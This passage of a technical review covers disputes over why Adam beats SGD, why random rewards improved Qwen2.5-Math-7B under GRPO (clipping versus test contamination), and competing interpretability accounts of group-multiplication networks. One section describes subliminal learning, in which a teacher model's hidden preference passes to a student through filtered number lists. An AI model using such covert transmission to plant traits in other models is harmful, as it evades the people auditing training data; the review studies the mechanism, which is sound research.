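| Molecules | None (the target is a number) | Graph transformer | Message-passing graph network |

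For each network, they searched over learning rates, batch sizes and four momentum values from 0.9 to 0.999, then compared the lowest training loss each optimizer reached. The search took 200 training runs for GPT on text.

The gap between SGD and Adam appeared even without softmax attention. At a batch size of 1,024, SGD's final loss on text was about 8 percent higher than Adam's in GPT, and about 10 percent higher when convolutions replaced the attention layers. The gap also appeared without rare words. SGD was about 11 percent worse on the genome, where the vocabulary is the four bases and a placeholder for unknown ones, and about 20 percent worse in the graph transformer, whose task has no classes.

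The vision transformer gave the opposite result, with SGD's loss about 12 percent lower than Adam's at a batch size of 256. This network has softmax attention and many dissimilar parts, and some of its training labels are much more common than others. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that any of these three features is enough to make Adam outperform SGD.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the 2024 experiment on photographs with 1/k class sizes, using a vision transformer. They first reproduced the gap in training loss, which was 0.183. When they used a more modern version of the network and limited the gradient size, the gap fell about 93 percent, to 0.012, although the classes were as unequal as before. Because they made several changes at once, the comparison can't show which one mattered.

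With the number of training examples fixed, most networks had a crossover batch size, below which SGD did better and above which Adam did better. The crossover was highest for photographs. Two networks had none: Adam did better on the genome with GPT even at a batch size of 1, and SGD did better on photographs with ResNet50 even at 65,536. Batch size alone therefore doesn't determine which optimizer does better. At 256, Adam did better on the genome and SGD did better with the vision transformer.

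### A model of the crossover

To explain these patterns, Zhang and colleagues compared two simpler methods. Sign descent with momentum stands in for Adam, and a version of SGD whose steps all have the same overall length stands in for SGD with limited gradients. For each method, an existing theorem gives an upper bound on the gradient's size after a fixed number of examples.

The comparison depends on two measures of curvature, L₂ and L∞. For a bowl-shaped loss whose curvatures line up with the individual weights, L₂ is the largest curvature and L∞ is the sum of them all. Their ratio r = L∞/L₂ is close to 1 if one direction dominates and equals the number of weights, d, if the loss curves equally in every direction. Subtracting the SGD bound from the sign-descent bound leaves a term proportional to

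B(L∞^(3/4)/d^(1/4) − L₂^(3/4)),

where B is the batch size. This term is negative when r is below d^(1/3), which is 10 for a model with 1,000 weights. Larger batches then favor sign descent, which either overtakes SGD at some batch size or leads from the start. When r is above d^(1/3), the SGD bound is better at every batch size.

The model is consistent with the crossover and both exceptions, but this is weak support. Zhang and colleagues assigned each network to a case based on which optimizer had won, and the model rules out only one pattern, in which Adam wins with small batches and SGD wins with large ones. Measuring r first and then predicting the winner would be a much better test. The two bounds also limit different measures of the gradient's size, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of which method will reach a lower loss.

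### When two causes need each other

Suppose SGD falls behind Adam only if the data contain many rare classes and the batches are large. The table gives invented values for how much higher SGD's loss is than Adam's.

| | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced classes | 0 | 0 |
| Many rare classes | 0 | 0.5 |

One group starts with rare classes and large batches, balances the classes, and sees the gap vanish. It concludes that rare classes cause the gap. A second group starts with the same setup, shrinks the batches, sees the gap vanish, and concludes that batch size causes it. Each group can also use its result to refute the other, because the first group's gap vanished while the batches were still large, and the second's vanished while some classes were still rare. All the measurements are correct, and both factors are causes. Both groups are wrong to infer that a factor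 produces the gap by itself because removing it made the gap vanish.

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Removing either factor here eliminates the whole gap, so it is pointless to ask what share of the gap each one explains.

Zhang and colleagues found an interaction when they altered a ResNet50 trained on photographs. They replaced batch normalization with layer normalization, and ReLU with GELU, a smoother activation function, first separately and then together. The table shows Adam's loss minus SGD's, so a positive number means SGD had the lower loss.

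| | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 0.797 | 0.584 |
| Layer normalization | 0.563 | −0.031 |

Switching from ReLU to GELU cut SGD's lead by 0.213 with batch normalization and by 0.594 with layer normalization. If the switch to GELU and the switch from batch to layer normalization had acted independently, SGD would still have led by 0.350 after both. The size of the interaction is uncertain, because the network with layer normalization and ReLU trained badly with either optimizer. But anyone who had tested each change only on its own would have concluded that neither could eliminate SGD's lead.

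Studies that vary several factors are therefore good at refuting claims that one factor is the only cause. A gap appeared in the genome experiment even though the data had no rare words, and the vision transformer showed no gap in Adam's favor despite rare classes. Neither result conflicts with the 2024 finding that making the classes unequal opened a gap in a particular residual network. Rare classes are still a contributing cause there, and probably on ordinary text with large batches too.

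Calling something "a contributing cause" is easy to defend, so the claim needs to specify a setting and the direction of the expected effect. The noise explanation did both by predicting that the gap on language tasks would shrink as batch size increased, but the gap grew.

### Unequal tuning

The auxiliary assumption that matters most in this dispute is that researchers tuned both optimizers well, because the gap to be explained is a difference between two tuned runs. If they tuned one badly, the gap may reflect the search for settings rather than the optimizers.

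Momentum is a good example. Many comparisons left SGD's momentum at the default of 0.9, including the full-batch experiments of 2023 and an influential 2024 study of unequal curvature by Yushun Zhang and colleagues. Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2024) found in *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models* that SGD did best at 0.98, though it still did worse than every other optimizer they tried. Srećković and colleagues also got their best SGD results at 0.98 with batches of 64 and 256.

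A parabola with curvature s shows why the difference matters. Gradient descent with momentum is stable there up to a learning rate of

2(1 + β)/((1 − β)s),

which is 38/s at a momentum of 0.9 and 198/s at 0.98. With the higher momentum, SGD can therefore use a learning rate about five times as high and move that much faster in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Noise and changing curvature make the benefit harder to predict in a real network, but *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) reports that higher momentum also raises the highest learning rate SGD can tolerate in language-model training. Leaving both optimizers at 0.9 looks fair, yet it can hold SGD back and enlarge the gap.

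The full-batch experiments were especially vulnerable to this problem, since momentum matters more with large batches. Poor tuning could have made the gap grow with batch size even if noise was the cause. But Srećković and colleagues tuned momentum and still found a much larger gap at a batch size of 1,024 than at 64, so the evidence against the noise explanation still holds.

Poor tuning can also make Adam perform worse. Its β₂ setting controls how long squared gradients stay in the average. At 0.95, a gradient loses half its influence in about 13.5 steps. That covers roughly 6,900 sequences with a batch size of 512, but fewer than 14 with a batch size of 1. To average over the same amount of text, a batch size of 1 needs a β₂ of about 0.9999. Marek and colleagues repeated an earlier study that had found Adam works poorly with very small batches, and traced that finding to a β₂ that was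 too low.

The same problem weakens some of the evidence that SGD can beat Adam. Srećković and colleagues reported that SGD did better in long runs with 410 million and 1 billion weights, but those runs used batches of 8 and 16 with β₂ fixed at 0.95. Zhang and colleagues at first kept β₁ and β₂ equal, so that each optimizer had two settings to tune. When they tuned the two separately for GPT on text, Adam caught up with SGD at batch sizes of 16 and 1, with β₂ at 0.999 and 0.9999 respectively. They argue that Adam is then essentially SGD because vₜ hardly changes, but a constant vₜ still gives each weight its own step size. There is strong evidence that SGD can match Adam with small batches, but not that it can beat a well-tuned Adam.

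There is also a mathematical reason to doubt any result in which SGD beats Adam. If ε is much larger than √vₜ, Adam divides every step by nearly the same number and so becomes SGD with a rescaled learning rate. A complete search over Adam's settings should therefore never do worse than SGD. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) confirmed this experimentally and found that changing the tuning procedure could easily change which optimizer performed best. SGD's 12 percent lead in the vision transformer is thus a lead over Adam with its usual small ε. Unequal tuning has also favored newer optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) examined claims that various alternatives train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the speedup fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights.

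With large batches, ordinary tuning can't fix SGD's poor performance, because SGD diverges before its learning rate is high enough. Glentis and colleagues overcame this by limiting sudden gradient spikes in a layer and the very uneven gradients of different tokens in the output layer. SGD could then train a model with 7 billion weights at a learning rate of 300, and its loss fell from more than 50 percent above Adam's to about 2.3 percent above. Most of the gap in that model therefore came from SGD's inability to use high learning rates. But limiting the gradients of individual tokens does part of what Adam does, and those gradients are probably uneven because some words are much rarer than others, so rare words could still be one reason that SGD does worse without these limits. The group also left SGD's momentum at 0.9, and a higher value might reduce the remaining gap.

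## Repeating an experiment on other language models and other data

Several results in the dispute over Adam and SGD held in one network and failed in another. Researchers need some reason to expect the two networks to behave alike before they can say what such a failure means. Biologists have the same problem when they use animals to study people. Aflatoxin, a poison that mold produces, causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in mice, so a researcher would draw opposite conclusions about humans from the two animals.

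The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this case in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). It seems that we can rely on results from rats only if we already know that aflatoxin works the same way in people, but then we wouldn't need the rats. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. He proposes learning the steps of the process in one system, then comparing the two systems only at the steps where they are likely to differ. Rats and mice both turn aflatoxin into a chemical that damages DNA, but mice neutralize this chemical much more efficiently. People resemble rats at that step, so rats are the better guide. The fact that mice stay healthy doesn't refute the claim that aflatoxin causes cancer by damaging DNA.

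If an effect doesn't appear in a second language model, the claim that it occurs in all language models is false. But its absence counts against an explanation of the effect in the first model only if the two models are alike in the parts that matter to that explanation.

### Checkable answers and clipped updates

Developers often improve a language model's mathematics by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several responses to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely. A popular method, GRPO, scores each response against the others in its group:

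A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If only one of four responses is correct, it gets a score of about 1.73 and the others each get about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive score and lowers the probability of every token in a response with a negative score.

The model usually makes several updates from the same batch of responses, and a clipping rule keeps it from changing too much. Let q be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. GRPO maximizes the average of

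min(qA, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where clip(·) limits q to the given range and ε is usually 0.2. As a result, a token in a rewarded response gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20 percent. A token in an unrewarded response gets no further push once its probability has fallen by 20 percent.

### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct rewards with worse ones when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, where it scored 49.4 percent before this training.

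| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The coin flip is the most surprising. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describe a standard way to measure how much a reward tells the model:

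J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of correct answers rejected).

A coin flip rewards correct and wrong answers equally often, so J is zero and the usual theory predicts no learning. Accuracy still rose by 15 to 20 points when the probability of a reward was changed to 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001. When the probability was zero, every response got the same reward, no updates occurred, and accuracy stayed the same.

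Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models. Random and incorrect rewards had little effect on Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. This refutes the claim that random rewards generally make language models better at mathematics. To explain why random rewards improved Qwen, researchers have to find out what Qwen has that the other models lack.

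### Clipping and the habit of writing code

One candidate explanation is Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. Before the extra training, it did so in 65 percent of its MATH-500 responses, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6 percent.

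Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how clipping can favor likely tokens even when rewards are random. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.5, so that clipping takes effect at 0.4 and 0.6. Between those limits, random pushes up and down cancel on average. Above 0.6 only the downward pushes remain, and below 0.4 only the upward ones, so the probability tends to stay near where it began. But a token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02. No probability can reach that, so its upward pushes are never clipped, while its downward pushes stop at 0.68. The net effect of clipping on a token that was already this likely can therefore only be to favor it.

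Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a problem without a language model. They used GRPO to train a policy to choose between two options with equal average rewards, and the policy drifted toward whichever option had been more likely at the start. A simpler training method without clipping did not cause this drift.

To test whether code improves accuracy, Shao and colleagues made several models begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. Rewarding any response that contained the word "python" also improved the Qwen math models but gave the other models little benefit. In Steel's terms, the models differ at a step after clipping. Clipping might strengthen Llama's habits too, but Llama has no habit of writing useful code, so this explanation predicts its failure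 to improve.

Shao and colleagues measured the habit of writing code before training, which makes their explanation less ad hoc than one that credits Qwen's success to some unspecified advantage. They also tried to suppress code by rewarding only responses without it. Format rewards then stopped helping, as expected, but incorrect rewards raised MATH-500 accuracy as much as before. Some other habit must also be able to produce gains, and they suggest less repetition. Random rewards are harder to test this way, because a reward that depends on the absence of code is no longer random.

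Shao and colleagues tested clipping more directly by turning it off, and by making only one update per batch so that it never took effect. Random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain. But these runs were very unstable, and some improved by chance, so a few failures are weak evidence that clipping is necessary. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they present clipping as the explanation, though they call code reasoning only a case study.

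### Test problems the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues proposed instead that Qwen had memorized many of the test problems during its original training on web text (contamination). Random rewards would then help it retrieve the memorized answers. To check for memorization, they showed each model the first 60 percent of a problem and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word.

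| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6 percent of the incomplete MATH-500 problems. This is very strong evidence of contamination, since nobody can reliably guess how a half-finished question ends. Shao and colleagues' results are also consistent with contamination. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' training data ended, every reward except the one for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The 2025 test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

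Contamination could still be present without causing the gains. Wu and colleagues tested this with newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as long expressions with fractions and squares. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made the model collapse. They concluded that contamination, rather than Qwen's mathematical ability, caused the original gains.

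This experiment changed more than contamination. The original runs trained on competition problems and these trained on arithmetic. The correct answers often had many decimal places, so a simple right-or-wrong reward would almost never have been positive. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for being close, using

r = 1 − ½ min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ min(|a − b|/(|b| + ε), 1),

where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant. An answer of 99.5 earns about 0.75 if the correct answer is 100. Correct rewards thus carried more information than in the original experiment.

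Clipping should also have less effect here. A typical token in the ten-step problems had a probability of about 0.5, and Wu and colleagues' own example implies that clipping gives no useful push at that probability. An uncontaminated test on which Qwen was already confident and usually right would distinguish better between the explanations. If random rewards still failed on that test, contamination would be a much more likely explanation than clipping.

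The two explanations also overlap. Wu and colleagues agree that clipping strengthens likely tokens, and disagree mainly about whether those tokens express a useful method or a remembered answer. Some of the solutions that Qwen produced from incomplete problems contained Python, so code may be part of what it remembers. But Qwen stayed accurate when researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, which recalling the answers can't explain. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, suggested in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that Alibaba may have trained Qwen on the same questions with different numbers. Qwen would then have learned a method for each familiar type of question, something between memorization and general skill.

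### The starting score

A gain also depends on how well the model scored before training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 when each question came in a chat format, which these models had not learned to use. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only brought it up to the accuracy it already had without that format. Shao and colleagues found that adding irrelevant placeholder text to the prompt could considerably raise the model's score before training.

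Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a better prompt, such as one with a few worked examples. On this view, part of the apparent improvement comes from measuring the original model poorly, rather than from a new ability. The experiments would still have some value, because it is surprising that rewards decided by coin flips can teach a model to cope with an awkward prompt. But the phenomenon would be much less important, and anyone explaining how reasoning improved would be explaining something that mostly didn't happen.

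### The strength of the starting model

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly on random rewards, with and without clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They rejected clipping as the cause of the gains and doubted that contamination could account for all of them. If these results hold up, clipping is not necessary for the gains.

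They also calculated that, under realistic settings, the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper limit. In their Qwen runs, clipping affected about 0.1 percent of tokens. They concluded that clipping provides no meaningful signal.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the ratio alone. With random rewards, the larger part is noise that averages to zero, whereas a small bias in one direction accumulates. If the noise in each step were 17 times the bias and independent of the noise in other steps, the total noise would grow with the square root of the number of steps, and the total bias would match it after 17², or 289, steps. Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps. This comparison is rough, because the clipping correction may partly cancel too and averaging over many responses reduces the noise, so the runs without clipping are better evidence.

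Chen and colleagues found that clipping makes the model's outputs more predictable, which fits the idea that clipping strengthens existing habits. But they deny that making outputs more predictable reliably improves accuracy. For example, when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME contests, accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

Their own explanation is that models gain from random rewards if they are already good at the task. Suppose n of the G responses to a problem are correct. Correct rewards, after subtracting the group's average, would give those n responses a total of n(G − n)/G. Chen and colleagues calculated how much of this total random rewards lose:

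average loss = n(G − n)/G, variance = n(G − n)/(4G).

With 16 responses, the variance is 1 if 8 are correct and about 0.44 if 14 are correct, which helps explain why training is smoother for strong models. But the average loss equals the total, so on average nothing is left to push the model toward correct answers. The formulas also give the same values for 2 correct responses as for 14. They explain why random rewards might harm a strong model less, but not why it would improve.

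The experimental evidence is more persuasive, though it has gaps. Without clipping, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1 improved from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps, then collapsed. It also improved with clipping. This shows that a Llama model can gain from random rewards, but it doesn't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama and its DeepSeek teacher show signs of it on MATH-500. The other new model that improved, QwQ-32B, comes from the same team as Qwen.

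They also point to a smaller Qwen math model that was probably contaminated but gained much less. This is evidence that contamination is not sufficient for a large gain, but it doesn't do much to show whether contamination is necessary. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports the idea that the starting model matters. It finds that surprising results like this one depend on how well the model can already do the task, measured by whether at least one of several attempts succeeds. Memorized answers would also raise that measure, so it is hard to separate ability from contamination without problems the model has not seen.

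### Looking for memory retrieval inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with incorrect rewards made the correct answers to MATH-500 problems more predictable to the model, while the text as a whole became less predictable. Neither Llama nor OLMo showed this split. Yan and colleagues interpret the split as a sign that Qwen had begun to retrieve answers instead of working them out.

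They traced the retrieval to layers 18 to 20 and tested this by restoring the original weights in part of each of those layers. On a group of MATH-500 problems that they considered leaked, accuracy fell from 98 to 86 percent, which removed more than half of the gain over the original model's 78 percent. Accuracy didn't change on LiveMathBench, which Qwen had probably not seen. Turning down selected units in layer 18 lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests by 3.8 points, and turning them up raised it by 4.4 points. Neither change had a consistent effect on LiveMathBench.

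These experiments are good evidence that particular layers contribute to the gains on older tests. The link to memorization depends on how Yan and colleagues chose the leaked problems. They counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, but a model that had learned to use code more often would also go from wrong to right on some problems. They also treated MinervaMath as contaminated because its scores changed so much, although Wu and colleagues had found that Qwen could complete almost none of its problems.

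In a later test, Yan and colleagues intervened only when an internal signal suggested memorization. This removed 19 of 128 newly correct answers on MATH-500 and left results on LiveMathBench unchanged. The intervention is usefully selective, but the other 109 new answers remained correct. They may depend on memory stored elsewhere, or on something other than memory.

### What else differed between the studies

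Gupta and Joshi conclude that the question is still open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. The table compares three studies that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards.

| | Shao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR | MATH |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
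| Batch size | 128 | 128 | 64 |
| GRPO with clipping | Rose about 21 points | Could fall | Rose in one run, fell in another |
| Without clipping | No reliable gain | Often rose | Stayed flat, using other algorithms |

Oertell and colleagues also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off long solutions. The algorithms that gave them flat results differ from GRPO in more than clipping. Chen and colleagues say they matched Shao and colleagues' settings except for the prompt. Their prompt asked the model to put its final answer in a box, an instruction they say the original lacked. But Shao and colleagues write that they used Qwen's official prompt, which includes it. The model is so sensitive to prompts that the difference could matter a great deal.

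The two groups may disagree less about clipping than it seems. Both found that runs without clipping can improve and that results vary widely from run to run. They disagree about how often runs without clipping improve, and settling that would take many runs under identical conditions. For now, the claim that clipping is necessary looks doubtful, but clipping could still have caused much of the gain in the original experiment.

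A better experiment would add the suspected causes to a model that lacks them. Researchers could train one copy of Llama on the MATH-500 solutions, a second on useful code for unrelated problems, and a third on neither, then give all three random rewards with and without clipping. This would also show whether clipping helps only a model that has something useful to amplify. Researchers can't learn this from Qwen alone, yet of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. The published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including random rewards as a control.

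### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

The failure of random rewards in other models surprised researchers, who had to explain it afterward. For subliminal learning, a theory gives a reason to expect a similar failure. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything except numbers, then trained a student on the lists. The student was a copy of the same model without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favorite animal, it answered "owl" more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent.

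The preference usually didn't transfer when the teacher and student came from different models. A theorem in the paper suggests why. Suppose both start with weights θ₀, and a small training step u gives the teacher its new preference. If the matrix J describes how the model's outputs change with its weights, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Ju. A student that takes a small step to reduce the squared difference moves in the direction JᵀJu. Its movement in the teacher's direction is then proportional to

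uᵀJᵀJu = ‖Ju‖²,

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any inputs, even ones that have nothing to do with owls, therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer. If the student starts from different weights, the difference between their outputs is no longer Ju, and the argument fails.

A failed transfer from one model family to another is therefore not evidence against this explanation. But the theorem covers only students that share the teacher's starting point, so it does not prove that a shared start is necessary. It also assumes a single small training step on the teacher's exact outputs. In the owl experiment, the student trained for many steps, using only numbers sampled from the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found the same dependence on a shared start in a small image network, where the theory is easier to apply.

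### Entangled tokens

The theorem doesn't identify which numbers transmit the preference. In *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed that some numbers are entangled with animals. A language model computes the probabilities of its tokens from an internal signal that has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, so it can't adjust every token independently. Making "owl" more likely may also make a number such as 087 slightly more likely. A teacher that prefers owls would then write 087 more often, and a student that learned to write 087 would also become more likely to produce "owl."

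Zur and colleagues tested the link by telling a model that it loved a particular number, which made the associated animal a more likely answer. They also found that entangled numbers were unusually common in the teachers' lists. When they stopped the teacher from choosing low-probability tokens, which should remove many of the entangled numbers, the student's preference weakened but didn't disappear.

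These results show that entanglement exists and leaves traces in the data, but its role in training is less clear. Prompting the model about a number could affect it differently from training it on thousands of examples, and restricting the teacher's choices changes more than the frequency of entangled numbers. The preference that remained after the restriction suggests that entanglement is only part of the explanation, or that some entanglement survived.

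### Transfer without leaked probabilities

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues altered the experiment further in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (ICLR 2026) by making the teacher always choose its most likely next token. Ordinary random sampling reveals information about the teacher's probabilities, because a number that becomes slightly more likely appears slightly more often. Under the new rule, a small increase has no effect unless it changes which token is most likely. Students could still acquire the teacher's preference.

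They traced the transfer to "divergence tokens", the few places in a list where teachers with different preferences, such as for owls or cats, would choose different numbers after the same earlier text. When they left these tokens out of the student's training loss, most of the transfer disappeared. The student's preference therefore depends heavily on a small part of the data, even though every list looks equally meaningless to a person.

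Schrodi and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning requires neither leaked probabilities nor entanglement between tokens that holds regardless of context. Their result refutes the claim that such entanglement is necessary, but entanglement could still add to the effect of divergence tokens under ordinary sampling. Removing it would then weaken the transfer without eliminating it, much as Zur and colleagues found when they restricted sampling.

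The two explanations may also describe different parts of one process. Masking the divergence tokens shows where the signal is, but not why a love of owls changes the teacher's choice there. If two numbers are almost equally likely, a link with "owl" could make one slightly more likely and so change which one the teacher chooses. Researchers could test this by checking whether owl-loving teachers choose owl-linked numbers at the divergence tokens more often than chance. They could then remove only those tokens and compare the effect with removing an equal number of other divergence tokens.

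Schrodi and colleagues found that small changes, such as rewording the prompts that produce the number lists, were usually enough to suppress the transfer. Even a replication that uses the same model could therefore fail because of different wording, without refuting either explanation. To learn from such a failure, researchers would first have to reproduce the effect with the original prompts, then reword them and check whether the divergence tokens had changed too.

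## Rival accounts of what a trained network computes

Some explanations of training depend on claims about what the trained network computes. The circuit-efficiency account of grokking, for example, assumes that a network contains one mechanism that memorizes and another that applies the general rule. Mechanistic interpretability researchers check such assumptions by trying to find the steps by which a trained network turns inputs into outputs. They can read every weight and repeat any experiment exactly, but two groups that studied the same kind of very small network still came to different conclusions about how it works.

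### Circuits

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons and connections that contains at least one path from the inputs to the outputs. A full explanation identifies the circuit and what the activity of each part represents. In a network that recognizes rectangles, for example, some neurons might detect edges, others right angles, and a last one might respond only when there are four right angles.

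Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish between an explanation that matches a network's outputs and one that matches its intermediate steps, layer by layer. A person can find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them one at a time, or by multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. Both methods give 5,050, so we can't tell from the answer which one the person used.

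### Combining permutations

The disputed networks learned to combine the members of a group. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two members into a third. One member, the identity, changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers used in modular addition form a group. So do the 120 ways of rearranging five cards in a row, since doing one rearrangement and then another is also a rearrangement. Mathematicians call these rearrangements permutations and the group S₅. The order matters in S₅, because swapping the cards in positions 1 and 2 and then those in positions 2 and 3 gives a different result from doing the swaps in the opposite order.

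The network receives two permutations, a and b, and has to identify ab, which means doing b first and then a. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. The network turns each permutation into a list of adjustable numbers (an embedding), passes both lists through one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and scores each of the 120 possible answers. These networks grok, meaning that they learn to answer pairs they weren't trained on long after they have fit the training pairs.

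### The account by representations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks use a branch of mathematics called representation theory. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

The simplest useful example for S₅ is the sign representation, which assigns 1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. The standard representation assigns each permutation a 4-by-4 matrix. The matrix moves five points in four-dimensional space, all the same distance apart, the way the permutation moves the five cards. With four cards, the points would be the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

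The proposed algorithm has three steps.

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of its diagonal entries. If c is correct, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

In one network, the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in the scores and nearly all the variation in the embeddings. Chughtai and colleagues then removed the part of the hidden layer's activity that matched the standard matrix for ab. The loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from random guessing. Removing the parts that matched a or b alone made no difference.

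Similar evidence came from networks, including some transformers, trained on six other groups. But networks that differed only in their random initial weights often used different representations, so the details varied even if the general algorithm was always the same.

### The account by cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same network and task. They found that most hidden neurons respond to a few simple facts about each permutation. Apart from the sign representation, they found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices.

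These facts correspond to cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such as the 24 permutations that leave the card in position 1 where it is. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that move the card in position 2 to position 1. A neuron that gives the same output for all members of each of these cosets responds only to which card ends up in position 1.

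One of their examples shows how such neurons can solve the task. Suppose b moves the card in position 5 to position k, and a moves the card in position j to position 1. The card that began in position 5 ends in position 1 exactly when j = k. The neuron receives 6 − 2j from a and 2k − 6 from b, for a total of

(6 − 2j) + (2k − 6) = 2(k − j).

This total is zero when the card ends in position 1 and nonzero otherwise. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to detect the cases where k is smaller than j. When either neuron is active, the network favors answers that don't put this card in position 1. Together, the 25 combinations of starting and final positions identify the correct permutation.

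This account also explains some of the evidence for representations. The trace of a standard matrix is the number of cards its permutation leaves in place, minus 1, so the score in step 3 of the representation algorithm is the number of cards that ab and c put in the same position, minus 1. A network that checks where individual cards land would produce similar scores without multiplying any matrices.

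Stander and colleagues tested their account by altering 128 trained networks.

| Change | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the embeddings of a and b | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of what a neuron receives from a or b alone | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

The results fit the example above. Reversing both signs still gives zero when j = k, but reversing only one stops the two contributions from canceling. The absolute value lets one neuron detect every nonzero total and cut the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues argued that the representation account does not predict this improvement.

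The representation account includes so little detail about how ReLU neurons multiply matrices that it hardly predicts the effect of replacing ReLU. Another research team later made the same interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method and got results in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but they were not a severe test of it in Mayo's sense, because a network that worked differently could pass them too.

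### Turning explanations into proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed a more demanding test in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. Researchers who understand how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. Wu and colleagues therefore turned explanations into programs that read a network's weights and calculate an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach.

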